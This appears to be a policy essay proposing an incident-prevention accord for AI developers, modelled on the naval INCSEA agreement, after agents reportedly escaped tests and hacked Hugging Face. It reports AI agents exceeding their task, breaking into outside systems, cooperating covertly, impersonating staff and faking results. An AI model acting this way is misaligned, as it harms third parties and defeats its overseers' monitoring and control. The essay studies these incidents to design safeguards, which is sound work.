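- A developer will not test an agent's ability to attack computer systems unless a monitoring system is watching the agent and someone on duty can stop it. If an agent gets out of the test environment, the developer will stop the test.
- A developer with good reason to think that its agent has entered another organisation's systems will tell that organisation within 24 hours, even if it does not yet know the cause.
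- Each developer will name a security contact who can respond at any hour. If an organisation reports an attack by unknown agents, the contact will check the developer's records and reply within two days.
- The developers' safety and security staff will meet at least once a year to discuss incidents and near misses. They will keep the discussion confidential and use it only to improve safety.

The AI equivalent of INCSEA's ban on aiming guns might be a ban on breaking into other people's systems. The victim could often detect a violation. But the ban would probably have done little in July, because nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack Hugging Face. Some of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. The monitoring clause therefore prohibits something that engineers control.

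It would probably have changed more than the other three. OpenAI was not running its usual monitors of the agents' reasoning during these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack. The duty to stop would have applied much earlier, in late May, if the team that saw agents on the internet had known whom to tell. But outsiders can see a pointed gun and not a missing monitor, so an auditor would have to check that the monitors were running.

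The duty to notify would have changed very little. Once OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, it told Hugging Face quickly, and it has been notifying the owners of other services where its models used exposed login details. The delay came from OpenAI not noticing the attack. The clause would be more useful when the victim has not noticed an attack, or when a company's lawyers want to say nothing until they know the cause. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a short deadline can produce unreliable reports if it is set on the assumption that the company has already found the cause. The first message should therefore contain only the basic facts, such as when the agent got in and which accounts it used.

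A named contact at each developer would have helped Hugging Face most directly, because on 16 July it could have asked every developer at once whether the agents were theirs. If OpenAI had then searched its records within two days, it might have found the answer before 19 July, when its agents gained administrator access to one of its own computing clusters.

The contact could also have helped with the investigation. Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse its logs of more than 17,000 events, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender's requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face instead used a freely available model on its own machines, and OpenAI gave it special access to OpenAI's models only afterwards. A contact would have to verify each request carefully, since hackers could pose as victims to get around the filters.

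The annual meeting would probably have come too late. OpenAI dates the agents' first message to 12 May, two months before the attack, so developers may need to meet every few months. Companies could still use such meetings to share lessons they will not publish. METR gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. Engineers at other companies could learn a lot from the unpublished excerpts, though OpenAI might be as reluctant to show them to competitors as to the public.

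Developers would have plenty of incidents to discuss. METR has documented 44 in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into outside companies from supposedly secure environments.

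The accord should also cover outside evaluators. In October 2026, agents in an evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data. This is Epoch AI's own account, from *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. An accord limited to the companies that build models might have missed the incident.

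### Private reviews and public accountability

Naval officers could admit mistakes at the INCSEA reviews partly because the reviews were private. Developers have similar reasons to want privacy, and since July they can point to what happened to a company that disclosed a lot.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI had already written publicly that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, a statement that seems very useful to the state's lawyers.

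The European Commission has also been asking OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed that agents had escaped and hacked other systems. It plans to open formal investigations as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarised on 4 December. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act exempts research and so does not cover such testing. A developer might conclude from all this that it should not disclose the next escape if the victim has not noticed.

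OpenAI had invited METR's investigators in voluntarily and could redact any non-public information. METR openly worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and it acknowledged that this concern affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its conclusions and did not think OpenAI had withheld anything important to them without saying so. Even so, readers of a voluntary investigation have to take into account that the investigators hope to be invited back.

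But privacy is harder to justify for developers than it was for the two navies. The navies' reviews mostly concerned risks to their own crews, who had agreed to serve. Hugging Face had to advise its customers to replace their access credentials, though they had not agreed to take any risk. A confidential accord that kept the incident between the two companies would have protected OpenAI, but customers could not have judged the danger, and California could not easily have asked a court whether OpenAI had been careless.

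OpenAI has also kept disclosing incidents despite publicity. In September it reported six more cases of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour and promised regular reports, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. This is only weak evidence that developers will keep disclosing incidents when doing so carries legal risk, because OpenAI was already under intense scrutiny and California had not yet sued.

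Aviation offers a reasonable compromise. American pilots can report near misses confidentially to a programme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator waives penalties for many of the unintentional violations they report. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI would keep near misses and engineers' frank discussions private, but require a company to publish the basic facts whenever its agents get into someone else's systems. The victim could still sue. Developers would dislike this, but victims may expose these incidents anyway.

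### What state backing could fix

Antitrust is probably the easiest obstacle for governments to remove. The Justice Department could publish guidance on warnings to victims and on meetings about past incidents. That might satisfy most companies, and it is roughly what the experts wanted in November. But only Congress could stop lawsuits by private plaintiffs like the four subscribers. Congress did something similar in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which temporarily protected companies from antitrust claims when they exchanged information about cyber threats. A new law could protect the four clauses without permitting an agreement to slow development.

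Congress could also keep the minutes of the private meetings out of damages suits. It should not protect the underlying facts, or a company could shield an embarrassing record by presenting it at a meeting.

The White House accord could help with the monitoring clause. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and they could include live monitoring of any test in which agents attack computer systems. The outside auditors could then check that companies do this monitoring. But companies will hire the auditors, who may hesitate to report a valuable client. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. That would make it harder for a company to ignore a bad audit.

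However, too much government involvement could ruin the private meetings. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if sharing exposes them to regulatory reporting requirements. It would be better for the law to require companies to notify victims but leave the meetings to the engineers.

State backing would help least when an attack crosses a border between rival countries. Washington cannot protect a Chinese developer from the Chinese government, and a Chinese company that receives a warning from OpenAI may suspect that the warning is a cover for American spying. OpenAI could send the technical details directly to the victim and a copy to the US government, which could pass them to Beijing through the new US–China incident channel.
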